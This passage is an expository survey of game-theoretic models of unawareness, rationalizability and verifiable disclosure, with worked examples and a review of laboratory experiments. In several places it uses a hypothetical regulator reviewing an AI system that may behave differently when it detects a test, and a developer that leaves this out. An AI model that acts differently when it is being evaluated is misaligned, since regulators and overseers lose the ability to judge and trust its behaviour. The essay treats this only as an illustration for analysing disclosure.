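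At each of her information sets, a player has a belief about the other players' strategies, or about as much of those strategies as she can conceive of. The belief has to be consistent with her having reached that information set. As play continues she updates it by the ordinary rules of probability, unless something happens that she had thought impossible, in which case she forms a new one. The procedure is then as follows:

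- *Round 1.* Keep each strategy that is optimal at every information set under some beliefs of this kind.
- *Round 2 and after.* For each information set, check whether strategies of the other players that survived the previous round could have led there. If they could, the player must be certain that the others are using surviving strategies. Keep each strategy that is optimal under some beliefs that satisfy this requirement and all the earlier ones.

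The strategies that survive every round are extensive-form rationalizable, and in a finite game each player has at least one. The requirement in the later rounds makes a player assume that the others are as sophisticated as the evidence allows. If she reaches a point that a sophisticated opponent could have brought about, she must assume that she faces one.

Prudent rationalizability, which Heifetz and colleagues define in the 2021 paper, follows the same steps with a stricter rule about beliefs. A player must give positive probability, however small, to every surviving strategy that could have led to her information set. Heifetz and colleagues argue that this caution suits people who may be missing part of the game, since an opponent's odd-looking strategy might make sense for reasons they cannot see.

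In the game between A and B, extensive-form rationalizability takes two rounds. In round 1, a B who is aware of the option to play down must plan to take it, because it gives B 3 instead of 2. This holds even if B expects never to get a turn, so it eliminates the extra equilibrium in which B plans to play across. In round 2, A is certain that an aware B will play down, so the cutoff for passing is again one half.

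Prudent rationalizability gives the same answer unless p is exactly one half. In that case, extensive-form rationalizability allows A either to pass or to end the game. A prudent A ends it, because in round 1 A must assign some probability to an aware B playing across, and this makes passing worth slightly less than 1.

### "Why did he tell me?"

Nobody tells anybody anything in that game. Heifetz and colleagues show what prudence adds with a variant of an example by the economist Erkut Ozbay, in which an announcer can make a decision maker aware of new states of the world. (Ozbay solved his own version with a refined equilibrium that gives the same prediction.) The two want the same thing. The decision maker chooses left, middle or right, and each of them then gets the payoff shown:

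| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **State 2** | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **State 3** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The announcer knows the odds but not the state itself. Either state 1, state 2 or state 3 is certain, or all three are equally likely. The decision maker is aware only of state 1, so if she hears nothing she chooses left. The announcer can mention state 2, state 3, both or neither. If he mentions only state 2, she realizes that he knows whether state 1 is certain, state 2 is certain, or the two are equally likely, but he cannot tell her which.

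Generalized Nash equilibrium does not determine the outcome. In one equilibrium, the announcer never speaks and the decision maker plans to choose left whatever he says. He gains nothing by speaking, and because he stays silent, her plan for responding to him is never tested. When state 2 is certain, they both get 0 although 5 was available. In another equilibrium, he speaks and she responds sensibly.

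Extensive-form rationalizability does not settle the question either. If she hears about state 2, she may think that state 1 is certain and that he mentioned state 2 only because he was sure she would choose left anyway. If he was sure of that, he lost nothing by mentioning it, so she cannot dismiss this explanation, and left, middle and right all remain rationalizable.

Prudence eliminates the explanation, and the rest of the solution follows in five rounds:

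1. The decision maker chooses left if she hears nothing. She also chooses left if she hears only about state 3, because left is then never worse than right and is better if state 1 occurs. After any mention of state 2, she might still do anything.
2. If state 1 is certain, the announcer can secure 3 by not mentioning state 2. Mentioning it would risk a different choice, so he doesn't. For the same reason he doesn't mention it if state 3 is certain. If state 2 is certain or all three are equally likely, he does mention it, because her default choice of left is then the worst she could do or tied for the worst.
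3. If she hears only about state 2, she asks why he told her. He would have kept quiet if state 1 were certain, so either state 2 is certain or, as far as she can conceive, states 1 and 2 are equally likely. Middle is best in both cases. If she hears about both states, she chooses middle or right.
4. If state 2 is certain, he mentions it alone and secures 5. If all three are equally likely, he mentions both new states, in the hope that she will choose right.
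5. If she hears about both, she concludes that all three are equally likely and chooses right.

She makes the best choice in every case, although he can only name possibilities. This depends on their having the same interests. If their interests are opposed, his reason for telling her may be less reassuring.

Schipper (2023), in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*, gives a more alarming example of what extensive-form rationalizability permits. A player may tell an opponent about an action that would greatly harm her, simply because she is certain he won't take it. Prudence rules this out if he might have some reason to take it. Schipper also shows that an analyst can find the surviving strategies without searching through possible beliefs, by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, which are those that some alternative beats. If a strategy makes no sense in the game an unaware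 player has in mind, the analyst must also delete it from the games that better-informed players have in mind, since those players know how he sees the situation.

### Prudence can change the prediction

In games where everyone moves once and simultaneously, requiring prudence only shortens the list of surviving strategies. Heifetz and colleagues show that it can also add strategies to the list when players move in sequence, even with full awareness. In their example, player 1 can take 6 and end the game, or choose b or c and give player 2 a turn. Player 2 then picks d, e or f, and f is never sensible for him.

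Under extensive-form rationalizability, player 2 reasons that player 1 would not have passed up a payoff of 6 unless she expected to do at least as well. She can expect 6 from c if she thinks he will answer with e. He therefore concludes that she chose c, which leaves e as his only rationalizable choice. Under prudent rationalizability, player 1 never chooses c, because it can bring her no more than 6 and exposes her to a small risk that he plays f. If player 2 does get a turn, he concludes that she chose b in the hope that he would foolishly play f. His best reply to b is d, so d is the only choice left to him.

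The *outcome* is less affected. Prudence predicts that player 1 takes 6 at once, which extensive-form rationalizability also allows. In the 2021 paper, Heifetz and colleagues conjectured that every prudent outcome is also extensive-form rationalizable. They had claimed a proof in an earlier draft and withdrawn it. The conjecture is false. In the April 2026 version of his paper on dominance, Schipper reports that Emiliano Catonini found counterexamples in 2024 for iterated admissibility, in ordinary games with full awareness. Schipper proves that this concept is equivalent to prudent rationalizability, so the counterexamples apply to prudent rationalizability too.

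Prudence can also lead to odd conclusions after a surprise. Suppose a player could have secured 10 by staying out of a game, but she enters and can now get at most 10. Entering was imprudent, but it may have been rational if she was certain how her opponent would reply. Once she has entered, though, prudent rationalizability no longer restricts what he expects of her, and he may expect a foolish move next. Heifetz and colleagues find this unsatisfactory and doubt that any single definition will handle both caution and the search for a good explanation of her move.

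### Playing, discovering and playing again

Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which she becomes aware of possibilities she had not conceived of. His 2021 paper models players who make discoveries while playing the same game repeatedly.

The process begins with a game with unawareness, in which the players use extensive-form rationalizable strategies. The modeler then rewrites the game so that each player is aware from the start of everything she was aware of at any point during play, including the end. The possible moves, the payoffs and what each player can observe of the others' moves stay the same. The players then play the rewritten game, and the modeler repeats the procedure. Awareness never shrinks, and a finite game has only finitely many rewritten versions, so the process eventually reaches a game that play no longer changes.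 Schipper calls this a self-confirming game.

Only then does he look for an equilibrium. A self-confirming equilibrium has to meet three conditions:

- Each player's awareness stays the same from the beginning of play to the end.
- Each player acts optimally, given her beliefs, wherever play actually goes.
- What she has observed by the end fits the beliefs she held throughout.

Her beliefs about what would have happened elsewhere in the game may be wrong, since nothing tests them. The principal's original game with her agent has no self-confirming equilibrium, because her awareness changes when he takes the third option. Schipper proves that every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process that leads to a self-confirming game, with extensive-form rationalizable play at every stage. That self-confirming game has a self-confirming equilibrium in which the players use only extensive-form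 rationalizable strategies.

After one round, the principal knows about the third option. She expects the agent to take it, so she does the job herself for a payoff of 1. Both players are now aware of the whole game, so there is nothing left to discover.

In Schipper's other main example, discovery stops too early. The agent again has his third option, and the principal now also has a move that he is unaware of. She can make it only if he first does the job in a particular way, and it leads to the outcome they both like best. He sees no reason to do the job that way, so he takes his third option. She discovers the option and stops delegating. He never discovers her move, because he never does the job in the way that allows it, so they settle permanently on an outcome that is worse for both.

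It would have gone better if the agent had mistakenly done the job in the way that looked worse to him. She would then have used her move, and he would have discovered it and wanted that outcome too. He would have had no reason to take his third option, so she would never have found out about it. Accidents in the first round can therefore affect who stays unaware of what, and the players don't learn what they have missed from the stable pattern in either case.

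Schipper notes that the principal would gladly tell the agent about her move, but the game gives her no way to do so. In the 2018 version's example, by contrast, her extra move would give her −1 and the agent 8. She never uses it, because every alternative is better for her, so he never sees it. Giving her a way to tell him would not help, since she has no reason to want him to know.

A better-informed player sometimes gains by demonstrating a move. In another of Schipper's examples, a woman and a man want to coordinate but disagree about where, as with the Bach and Stravinsky concerts, and they play twice. She also has an outside option worth 2 to her, and he is unaware of it. If she just plays the coordination game, he doesn't know that she gave anything up. So she takes the outside option in the first round, which makes him aware of it, and turns it down in the second. He then infers that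 she expects more than 2, which she can get only at her preferred place, and he meets her there.

The model assumes that players care only about their payoff in the current game, not later ones (the coordination example counts both rounds as a single game). It also assumes that a player learns her own payoff at the end of each game. Schipper admits that this can be unrealistic, since Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays without immediately realizing that the radiation was harmful. The same limitation would matter for a regulator, who might discover an AI system's capability long before anyone knows what harm it causes.

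Players in the main model also never suspect that they are missing something. Schipper sketches an extension in which a player who does suspect this tries an otherwise unattractive move to see what happens. Her suspicion can persist in a self-confirming equilibrium only if she decides not to investigate further.

Pierfrancesco Guarino analyzed what players must believe about one another for extensive-form rationalizability to describe their behaviour under unawareness. Roughly, each must keep believing that the others are rational as long as the evidence permits, and must believe that the others reason in the same way. Andrés Perea studied the corresponding question for static games, in which all players move once, at the same time. Yasuo Sasaki observed that a Nash equilibrium of a static game may not be a stable convention when players are unaware of some moves, and proposed a condition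 much like self-confirming equilibrium. With Kobayashi and Tada, he later combined that condition with rationalizability.

### First encounters and repeated relationships

For a first encounter, rationalizability is easier to defend than equilibrium, because it doesn't require the players to know things they could only have learned from experience. Prudent rationalizability is preferable when one player must decide whether to make another aware of something and can't be sure how the other will react. Suppose the regulator is reviewing the first system of its kind, and the developer mentions that such systems may behave differently when they detect a test. She has no past disclosures to compare this with, but she can still ask what the developer stood to gain or lose by mentioning it.

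Self-confirming equilibrium fits a repeated relationship better, but only once play no longer produces discoveries. If each review still turns up a kind of risk that the regulator had never considered, she has no stable pattern to rely on, however many reviews she has done. If the surprises have stopped, she can't tell from that alone whether she now knows everything relevant or is like Schipper's agent, who could repeat the game forever without seeing the move he was unaware of.

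## Disclosure to a receiver who does not know what to ask

Someone who suspects that the other side is hiding bad news can protect herself by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. Since the early 1980s, economists have argued that this is often enough to make the other side disclose everything. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) illustrates the argument with restaurants that health inspectors grade from A to F. An A restaurant will post its grade. Customers who see no grade therefore rule out an A, so a B restaurant posts its grade too, rather than leave people wondering where between B and F it falls. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only an F restaurant has nothing to gain by posting.

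This process is called unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and Milgrom and John Roberts developed it further in 1986. Some economists concluded that firms will make many financial disclosures voluntarily, so regulators need not require them.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as Heifetz and colleagues set it out, a seller knows the quality of his goods and wants to sell as many units as he can. The buyer doesn't know the quality, and the better it is, the more units she wants. The seller can certify that the quality lies in any range that includes the truth, so he may be vague or silent but cannot lie. This is called verifiable disclosure. In the model's only sequential equilibrium (a refinement of Nash equilibrium for games with several moves), the true quality is always the lowest in the range he certifies, and the buyer purchases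 as if she knew this, so even a vague certificate doesn't mislead her.

### A game with a quality and a feature

Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A good has quality 2 or 3, and it has either feature a or feature b. The seller knows which, and the buyer does not. She can buy one to four units at $4 each. Production costs nothing, so the seller earns $4 a unit. The buyer's payoff, after paying, is as follows:

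| | (2,a) | (2,b) | (3,b) | (3,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 unit** | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| **2 units** | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| **3 units** | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| **4 units** | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

Her best purchase is one unit if the product is (2,a), two if it is (2,b), three if it is (3,b) and four if it is (3,a). She therefore buys more with feature a than with feature b at quality 3, but less at quality 2. The seller can send a message about quality alone, such as "the quality is 2", or about quality and feature together. Either way, he can leave open any set of possibilities that includes the true one.

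Suppose first that both of them know about the feature. Prudent rationalizability, the cautious round-by-round procedure from the previous section, then works down from the best good to the worst:

1. If the seller proves exactly what the good is, the buyer purchases the right amount. After a vague message she might buy various amounts, but never more than suits the best good he has left open, or less than suits the worst.
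2. A seller with (3,a) proves it. That guarantees him four units, and anything vaguer risks fewer.
3. After a vague message, the buyer therefore rules out (3,a).
4. A seller with (3,b) can no longer hope to pass for (3,a). He secures three units by excluding both of the quality-2 goods, for instance by saying that the quality is 3.
5. If a message leaves a quality-2 good open, the buyer concludes that the quality is 2.
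6. A seller with (2,b) secures two units by excluding (2,a).
7. If a message leaves (2,a) open, the buyer concludes that the good is (2,a) and purchases one unit.

The buyer makes the best purchase in every case. A seller with (2,a) can say "the quality is 2" and leave out the feature, but the buyer will reason that a seller with (2,b) would have disclosed b.

The argument depends on the buyer's caution. Heifetz and colleagues note that it fails under extensive-form rationalizability, which allows her to assume the best quality in a vague certificate's range. They also show that the certificates need not be ranges, but for every quality the seller must have one that proves exactly that quality.

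### The same words to an unaware buyer

Now suppose that the buyer has never thought of the feature and the seller knows this. She values every good as if it had feature b, so she expects to do best with two units at quality 2 and three at quality 3. As long as he talks only about quality, she reasons in a smaller game tree with two kinds of good. If he mentions the feature, even vaguely, she moves to the full tree.

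Unraveling still works along the dimension the buyer knows about. A seller whose quality is 3 says so, and she treats anything vaguer as quality 2. But a seller with (2,a) earns more by not mentioning the feature. If he mentions it, he cannot rule out (2,a), so a sceptical buyer purchases one unit and he earns $4. If he says only that the quality is 2, she purchases two units and he earns $8. She expects a payoff of 16 but gets 8, when she could have had 14 by buying one unit. He gains 4 and she loses 6, so their combined payoff falls by 2.

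The message "the quality is 2" is true in both versions of the game. An aware buyer notices that the message leaves something out and therefore buys one unit, but an unaware buyer does not notice the omission.

A seller with (3,a) does tell the buyer about the feature, because it raises his sales from three units to four. With (2,b) and (3,b), her assumption about the feature happens to be correct, so she buys the right amount whether or not he mentions it. Only the bad news, (2,a), stays hidden. Heifetz and colleagues had already reached this result in a more general two-dimensional model. (The formal statement in Li and Schipper's draft omits a "not", so it has the seller fully revealing (2,a), but the discussion before it makes the meaning clear.) In their laboratory test, Li and Schipper saw less unraveling when the buyer was unaware, though the difference was only marginally significant.

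The result also depends on what the unaware buyer assumes by default, because a seller benefits from her unawareness only when the truth is worse than that assumption. If she had valued every quality-2 good as if it were (2,a), a seller with (2,b) would have had a reason to mention the feature, and a seller with (2,a) would have had nothing to hide.

### An illustration with a regulator

Suppose the hypothetical regulator takes the buyer's place and has to decide how many of four proposed uses of an AI system to permit. The developer wants her to permit as many as possible. Quality corresponds to the system's score, moderate or strong, on a test of its safeguards. The feature corresponds to whether the system behaves differently when it detects a test. When the score is moderate, she should permit two uses if the system behaves the same way outside tests, and one if it does not.

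She is a sceptical reader who would assume the lower score if the developer left the score out. The developer truthfully reports the moderate score but doesn't mention test detection, and she permits two uses. Her scepticism has secured an honest answer to the question she thought of. Asking more questions about the score, or asking for more decimal places, would not have helped her.

This argument comes from a model of buyers and sellers, and is not evidence of how AI developers behave. The game in the model also ends with the purchase, whereas a regulator who later discovers an omission might be able to punish it. A developer that expected this would have more reason to disclose the information.

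### Other reasons for silence

Sellers may keep quiet even when the buyer is aware of everything, partly because disclosure costs money. A seller won't pay $5 for a certificate that would bring in only one more $4 sale. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this explanation to Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, who showed in the early 1980s that when disclosure is costly, sellers below some threshold withhold what they know. But according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), an equilibrium with unraveling still exists as long as the cost never exceeds the value that investors would assign to the worst possible information.

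Ronald Dye gave a different reason in 1985. The buyer may not know whether the seller has any evidence, so a seller with bad news can pass for one with no evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that the difficulty arises because a sender with no evidence cannot prove that he has none.

The buyer can still infer something from the seller's silence. Suppose that quality is the only dimension in Li and Schipper's game, that its two values, 2 and 3, are equally likely, that the seller has proof half the time, and that he never volunteers a quality of 2. If he says nothing, the buyer lowers her probability of quality 3 from 1/2 to 1/3. She then buys two units, whereas at 1/2 she would have been indifferent between two and three. She learns less from his silence than she would if he were certain to have proof.

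*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unraveling can also fail when information is only partially verifiable, because some senders then have no message that distinguishes them from all the others. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines receivers who choose among only a few actions and so cannot adjust finely to what they learn. Li and Schipper's buyer has only four choices, but unraveling still occurs because each kind of good has a different best purchase. A regulator who can only approve or refuse would be in a weaker position, because a developer just above her threshold for approval has no reason to be precise.

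In all these cases the receiver knows what the sender might be keeping quiet about. She can pay for the certificate, require the sender to collect evidence, or give herself more options than yes and no. None of this helps with a feature she has never thought of, because she doesn't know to ask for a certificate or evidence about it.

### Naming possibilities without proving anything

Li and Schipper's seller can prove what he says, but the announcer in the previous section's game can only name possibilities. That game is a variant of one in Ozbay's *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (2007). The odds that the decision maker assigns to a new state need not bear any relation to the true odds. She learns from the announcement itself only that the state is possible and that the announcer knows more about it than she does.

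A small change in payoffs makes the announcer behave like the seller. Suppose he no longer shares her interests but gets 3 whenever she chooses left and nothing otherwise, while her payoffs stay the same. She still chooses left if he says nothing. He will never mention state 2, because she might respond by choosing middle. When state 2 is certain, she gets 0 from left, although middle would have given her 5. She did well before by asking why he had told her, but when he says nothing, she has no cause to ask.

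### Whether a rival would speak up

The receiver may not have to rely on a single sender. If one party gains from her ignorance, another may lose from it and want to inform her. Milgrom and Roberts made the related argument in 1986 that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can make up for a receiver's lack of sophistication.

*Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2019) extends the idea to unawareness. Voters in the model are unaware of some political issues and unsure where the candidates stand on the others. Each candidate sends messages that raise some issues and give some information about her position. She may be vague or silent, but she cannot lie. Each voter then chooses the candidate who seems closest to her on the issues that came up. Under prudent rationalizability, the election has the same outcome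 as it would if every voter were aware of every issue and knew every candidate's position.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it depends on several conditions together. Schipper and Woo show with examples that it can fail if there is too little competition, if candidates cannot send different messages to different voters, or if voters don't reason far enough about why a candidate raised an issue. If voters' limited reasoning is the only problem, letting candidates talk about their opponents' positions restores the result.

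Firms that compete for customers have weaker reasons to disclose, because a firm that reveals a problem with its rival's product may also reveal the same problem in its own. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) suggests, without a formal model, that a firm might do this anyway if its rival looks sufficiently worse. If there are two harmful ingredients, each firm might expose the one it uses less of, and both would then wish they had agreed to disclose neither.

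In *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies*, Schmitt and Bruckner (2022) model two firms whose products may have deficiencies. Only some consumers are aware of this possibility, and only some have the expertise to check for deficiencies. Once either firm discloses its own deficiency, all consumers become aware that deficiencies exist.

This can produce two equilibria in the same market. Suppose that deficiencies run from 0 to 1, that consumers who are aware but cannot check expect 1/2, and that the firms' actual deficiencies are 1/4 and 1/3. If the products are moderately similar, one consumer in ten is aware, and half of the aware consumers are experts, then both firms disclosing is an equilibrium, and so is both staying silent. A firm that discloses alone reveals to most of its customers that its product has a deficiency. But if the other firm discloses, every consumer becomes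 aware, and a firm whose deficiency is smaller than consumers expect does better to disclose it.

If both deficiencies are similarly large, silence is the only equilibrium. More competition encourages disclosure when few consumers are aware, but can discourage it when most are. Schmitt and Bruckner assume that even aware consumers do not draw the sceptical inference from silence, so their model cannot separate the effect of unawareness from the effect of credulity.

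A rival developer is useful to a regulator if it knows about the risk, can reach her, and does not have the same problem itself. If every developer's system behaved differently when tested, none of them would gain much by telling her that systems can do this. A developer whose system behaved the same whether or not it was being tested would have a reason to tell her, like the seller with good news.

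### Whether she can distrust a silence she cannot interpret

A second reply is that the regulator may be aware of her own unawareness. If she suspects that her questionnaire is incomplete, she could treat silence about the missing part as bad news too. Theorists have developed some of the tools she would need, including Halpern and Rêgo's unnamed moves and the exploratory moves of Schipper's suspicious player. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory in 2017 in which a decision maker assigns a probability to discovering consequences she cannot now imagine and a value to those consequences.

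In the quality-and-feature game, a buyer who suspects she is missing something can learn from the seller's silence, even without a list of what he might be withholding. Suppose she has learned that the quality is 2 and thinks there may be something else about the good that she hasn't considered. She gives probability 1/2 to there being nothing, 1/4 to a pleasant surprise and 1/4 to an unpleasant one. The seller says no more. She can reason that he would have told her about a pleasant surprise, as the seller with (3,a) does, so she rules that out, and the probability of an unpleasant one rises to 1/3.

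But it doesn't change what she does. Suppose she guesses correctly that an unpleasant surprise would give her the payoffs of (2,a), and that otherwise the good is (2,b). If s is the probability of an unpleasant surprise, one unit is worth 14s + 10(1 − s) to her and two units are worth 8s + 16(1 − s). One unit is better only if s is above 1/2, so at s = 1/3 she still buys two, and the seller with (2,a) still profits from keeping quiet.

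If she is suspicious enough to put s above 1/2, she buys one unit from any seller who discloses only that the quality is 2. A seller with (2,b) then loses $4 if he discloses nothing more. He can avoid this loss by telling her about the feature and proving that he has the harmless version, which leads to the same outcome as full awareness. Strong suspicion can therefore restore unraveling, even though the buyer could not have asked about the feature herself.

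This depends on there being only one feature to clear up. A developer could show the suspicious regulator that its system behaves the same way in and out of tests. But if she thinks her list is incomplete and cannot say what is missing, that proof gives her no reason to stop being suspicious. The developer would have to prove that nothing else is wrong, and no document can establish that to someone who doesn't know what "else" includes. Unraveling requires each kind of sender to have a certificate that proves exactly what he is, and here the honest developer does not have one. A regulator who assumed the worst regardless would refuse good systems along with bad ones. She also has no specific worst case to assume, as she would with a known grading scale, because she cannot name a problem she has never thought of.

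Halpern and Piermont study the related problem of how such a person should change her beliefs when somebody names a new possibility. Until then, she represents what she may be missing with "shadow propositions", which stand for things she cannot describe. When she hears about a new possibility, she learns that her list of possibilities was incomplete, so she discards the states in which it was complete.

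Suppose the regulator thinks her list of risks is 80 percent likely to be complete. She puts the probability that the system is dangerous at 10 percent if the list is complete and 50 percent if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 18 percent. The developer then mentions a risk she had never considered, without saying whether its system has it. She now knows her list was incomplete, and her estimate rises to 50 percent. This change violates reverse Bayesianism, Karni and Vierø's 2013 rule that learning of new possibilities should leave the relative likelihoods of the old ones unchanged. Halpern and Piermont think the rule is inappropriate for people who can reflect on their own unawareness, because the existence of the new possibility may itself be informative.

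If they are right, a developer has a further reason to stay silent, because raising a problem can alarm a regulator even when the developer's own system does not have it.

The developer may also worry about how the receiver will understand what it says. In Halpern and Piermont's restaurant example, customers have never heard of the grading system. A restaurant with a B is above average, but if its owner thinks customers will read the grades as pass and fail, he may prefer not to post it. Unawareness can therefore lead a developer to withhold moderately good news as well as bad. Halpern and Piermont assume that a customer who is unaware of the grades can conclude nothing when none is posted. This assumption fits someone with no suspicions better than it fits the buyer who rules out pleasant surprises.

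### Requiring disclosure or only raising awareness

The law can require senders to disclose information they won't volunteer. Li, Peitz and Zhao compare two kinds of rule in a market where one firm sells a product with a potentially harmful ingredient. Some consumers know the product may contain such an ingredient but don't know how much. The rest are unaware of the ingredient. The firm can advertise the amount at no cost, but the advertisement also reaches some of the unaware consumers, who then want less of the product.

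Let ρ be the share of consumers who are aware from the start and Δ the further share that an advertisement would make aware. If the product is valuable enough for the firm to sell to both groups, it discloses the amount θ only when

θ ≤ θmax × ρ / (ρ + 2Δ)

where θmax is the largest possible amount. If advertising makes nobody newly aware, Δ is zero and the firm always discloses, as in ordinary unraveling. With ρ at 0.4 and Δ at 0.2, it discloses only if the amount is in the lower half of the range. If ρ falls to 0.1, it discloses only in the lowest fifth. Disclosure is free in this model, but telling the aware has a cost because the unaware may overhear. A firm that can aim its advertising more precisely at people who already know about the ingredient will therefore disclose more often.

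The stricter of the two rules requires the firm to reveal both the ingredient and the amount. The milder one requires it to reveal only that the ingredient is present, which raises awareness and lets the firm decide whether to publish the amount. No firm would voluntarily reveal the ingredient but not the amount. But if the milder rule reaches every consumer, the two rules have the same effect, because aware consumers can distrust silence about the amount, and unraveling then leads the firm to disclose it.

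Once the firm is in the market, consumers do best under full disclosure, next best under the milder rule that only requires raising awareness, and worst with no rule. The firm profits most with no rule and least under full disclosure, so a strict rule may keep it from entering. Li and colleagues find that full disclosure is best for consumers when the cost of entry is low, that the milder rule is best when the cost is somewhat higher, and that no rule is best when either requirement would keep the product off the market. If the firm can pay to remove the ingredient, full disclosure gives it the strongest incentive to do so, which makes full disclosure the best rule in more cases.

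Li and colleagues also cite field evidence from parts of Los Angeles that began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores then improved, fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, and customers responded more to differences in hygiene. Li and colleagues say the last finding is consistent with customers having been unaware of the risk, but acknowledge that the results do not contradict the standard model, in which customers were aware all along.

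In both of these models the authority knows more than the consumers do. It can order a firm to reveal an ingredient because it has heard of the ingredient. Schmitt and Bruckner consider what an authority can do when it is unaware too, and give the example of the substandard FFP2 face masks sold in early 2020. An authority that is unaware of a deficiency cannot run an information campaign about it or set a minimum standard for it. Schmitt and Bruckner conclude that the authority can still promote competition, which makes firms more willing to disclose in the short term when unawareness is this extreme.

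Li and colleagues mention another kind of rule that an unaware authority could write, although they do not present it that way. Food law in several countries requires firms to declare every ingredient. A legislator can write such a rule without knowing which ingredients are harmful, as long as she knows that products have ingredients. Consumers may still learn nothing from the declaration because, as Li and colleagues note, a seller can put the information in fine print that they never read.

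## Laboratory tests of disclosure and unawareness

To test the predictions about aware and unaware buyers in a laboratory, experimenters need participants who are unaware of something. They can use each participant only once, because someone who has become aware of it cannot be made unaware again.

### Fifteen rounds without the feature

Li and Schipper solved this by letting subjects get used to a simpler game. For 15 rounds, people traded a good whose quality was either 2 or 3, and the instructions mentioned nothing else about it. The seller saw the quality and sent a message that could be vague but not false. The buyer chose how many units to buy, and both then saw the true quality and their own payoffs.

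In round 16 the good also had feature a or b, which turned the game into the quality-and-feature game from the previous section. In the control sessions, both players learned about the feature and the new payoffs from the computer. In the unawareness sessions, only the seller did. If he mentioned the feature in his message, even vaguely, the buyer got an explanation and the new payoff table. Otherwise she saw the same kind of screen as in the first 15 rounds.

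The computer split each session into groups of six. In every round, it paired subjects at random within their group and assigned the roles again, so they had little chance to build a reputation. By round 16, most had been both buyer and seller. Pairing subjects only within their group kept the groups independent of one another.

The 2017 draft covers 378 participants at the University of California, Davis, 192 of them in the control treatment. The comparison uses only the pairs that drew the worst combination, quality 2 with feature a, because the theory predicts a difference there. Outcomes unraveled in 15 of 35 such pairs (43 percent) when the buyer was aware of the feature and in 5 of 23 (22 percent) when she was not. The one-sided p-value is 0.084, which Li and Schipper call marginally significant.

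The 378 people formed 189 pairs in round 16, but the test uses only the 58 pairs that drew the worst combination. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about −2 to 45 percentage points. The test also treats the 58 pairs as independent, although the 35 control pairs came from only 32 groups, so at least two of them share a group.

Beyond a difference between the treatments, the theory also predicts that all 35 control pairs should have unraveled and that none of the other 23 should have. Against these predictions, the larger error is in the control treatment, where everybody knew about the feature.

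### Silence or confusion

The two percentages measure slightly different behaviour. Every message available to a seller with the worst combination leaves that combination possible. If the buyer is aware of the feature, Li and Schipper's definition therefore counts the outcome as unraveled whenever she buys one unit, whatever he said. If she starts out unaware, the outcome counts only if the seller tells her about the feature and she then buys one unit. All five unraveled cases in the unawareness treatment therefore involved a seller who mentioned the feature, which in theory he never does.

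The other 18 cases are ambiguous. Those sellers may have kept quiet about the feature, as the theory predicts. But they may also have mentioned it and the buyers then bought the wrong amount, which would give the same count without any seller having taken advantage of a buyer's unawareness.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Li and Schipper again find the predicted difference between the treatments, but they trace it to buyers who became confused when sellers naively made them aware of the feature. This supports the predicted outcome but not the mechanism. In the theory, unraveling fails because the seller stays silent. Once these buyers were aware of the feature, they should have reasoned like the buyers in the control treatment.

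The experiment now has one American sample and two Chinese ones. *Online Appendix for “Disclosure under Unawareness”* (Li and Schipper, 2025) reproduces the screens that the Chinese subjects saw, which suggest one possible source of the confusion. Buyers in the control treatment saw the new payoff table before the seller's message arrived, and they read that the seller knew which feature the good had and could not misstate it. Buyers who learned about the feature from the seller saw the table and the message together on one screen, and the explanation there didn't say that the seller knew the feature or had to state it truthfully. In the second Chinese sample, the explanation added a reminder that the message had to contain the true quality number, but it still gave no rule about the feature. These buyers might reasonably have been unsure how to interpret the message.

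It is also debatable whether the other buyers were unaware in the strict sense. The instructions said that the quality was 2 or 3, so a buyer could have considered whether anything else mattered and confidently ruled it out. When the seller says nothing, such a buyer would behave like an unaware one, and the experiment has no equivalent of the three-contract test to tell them apart.

In *The Doors of Perception*, Charness and Sontuoso (2022) study a game in which each player privately picks one of several visual objects and tries to match the other's choice. They vary which attributes of the objects the players are aware of. This design avoids the problem of a seller who explains the game badly, but it involves no disclosure.

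### Receivers who know exactly what is missing

The poor result in Li and Schipper's control treatment is not unusual. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested one of the simplest possible disclosure games. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5 and shows it to the sender, who either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is. The receiver knows that a blank screen means the sender chose not to report. In theory, senders report every number except possibly 1, and receivers who see a blank screen guess 1.

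The experiment had 324 subjects, who each played 45 rounds. Two later experiments each changed one thing about the game. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) added a second sender, and *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) gave the sender a second number. The table shows how often senders disclosed each number, in percent.

| Number | Jin and colleagues | Sheth, one sender | Two senders | Farina and Leccese, one number | Two numbers |
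|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11.0 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| **2** | 44.5 | 24.6 | 41.3 | 29.1 | 51.2 |
| **3** | over 80 | 71.4 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| **4** | over 90 | 91.1 | 97.7 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| **5** | over 90 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 94.6 | 92.9 |

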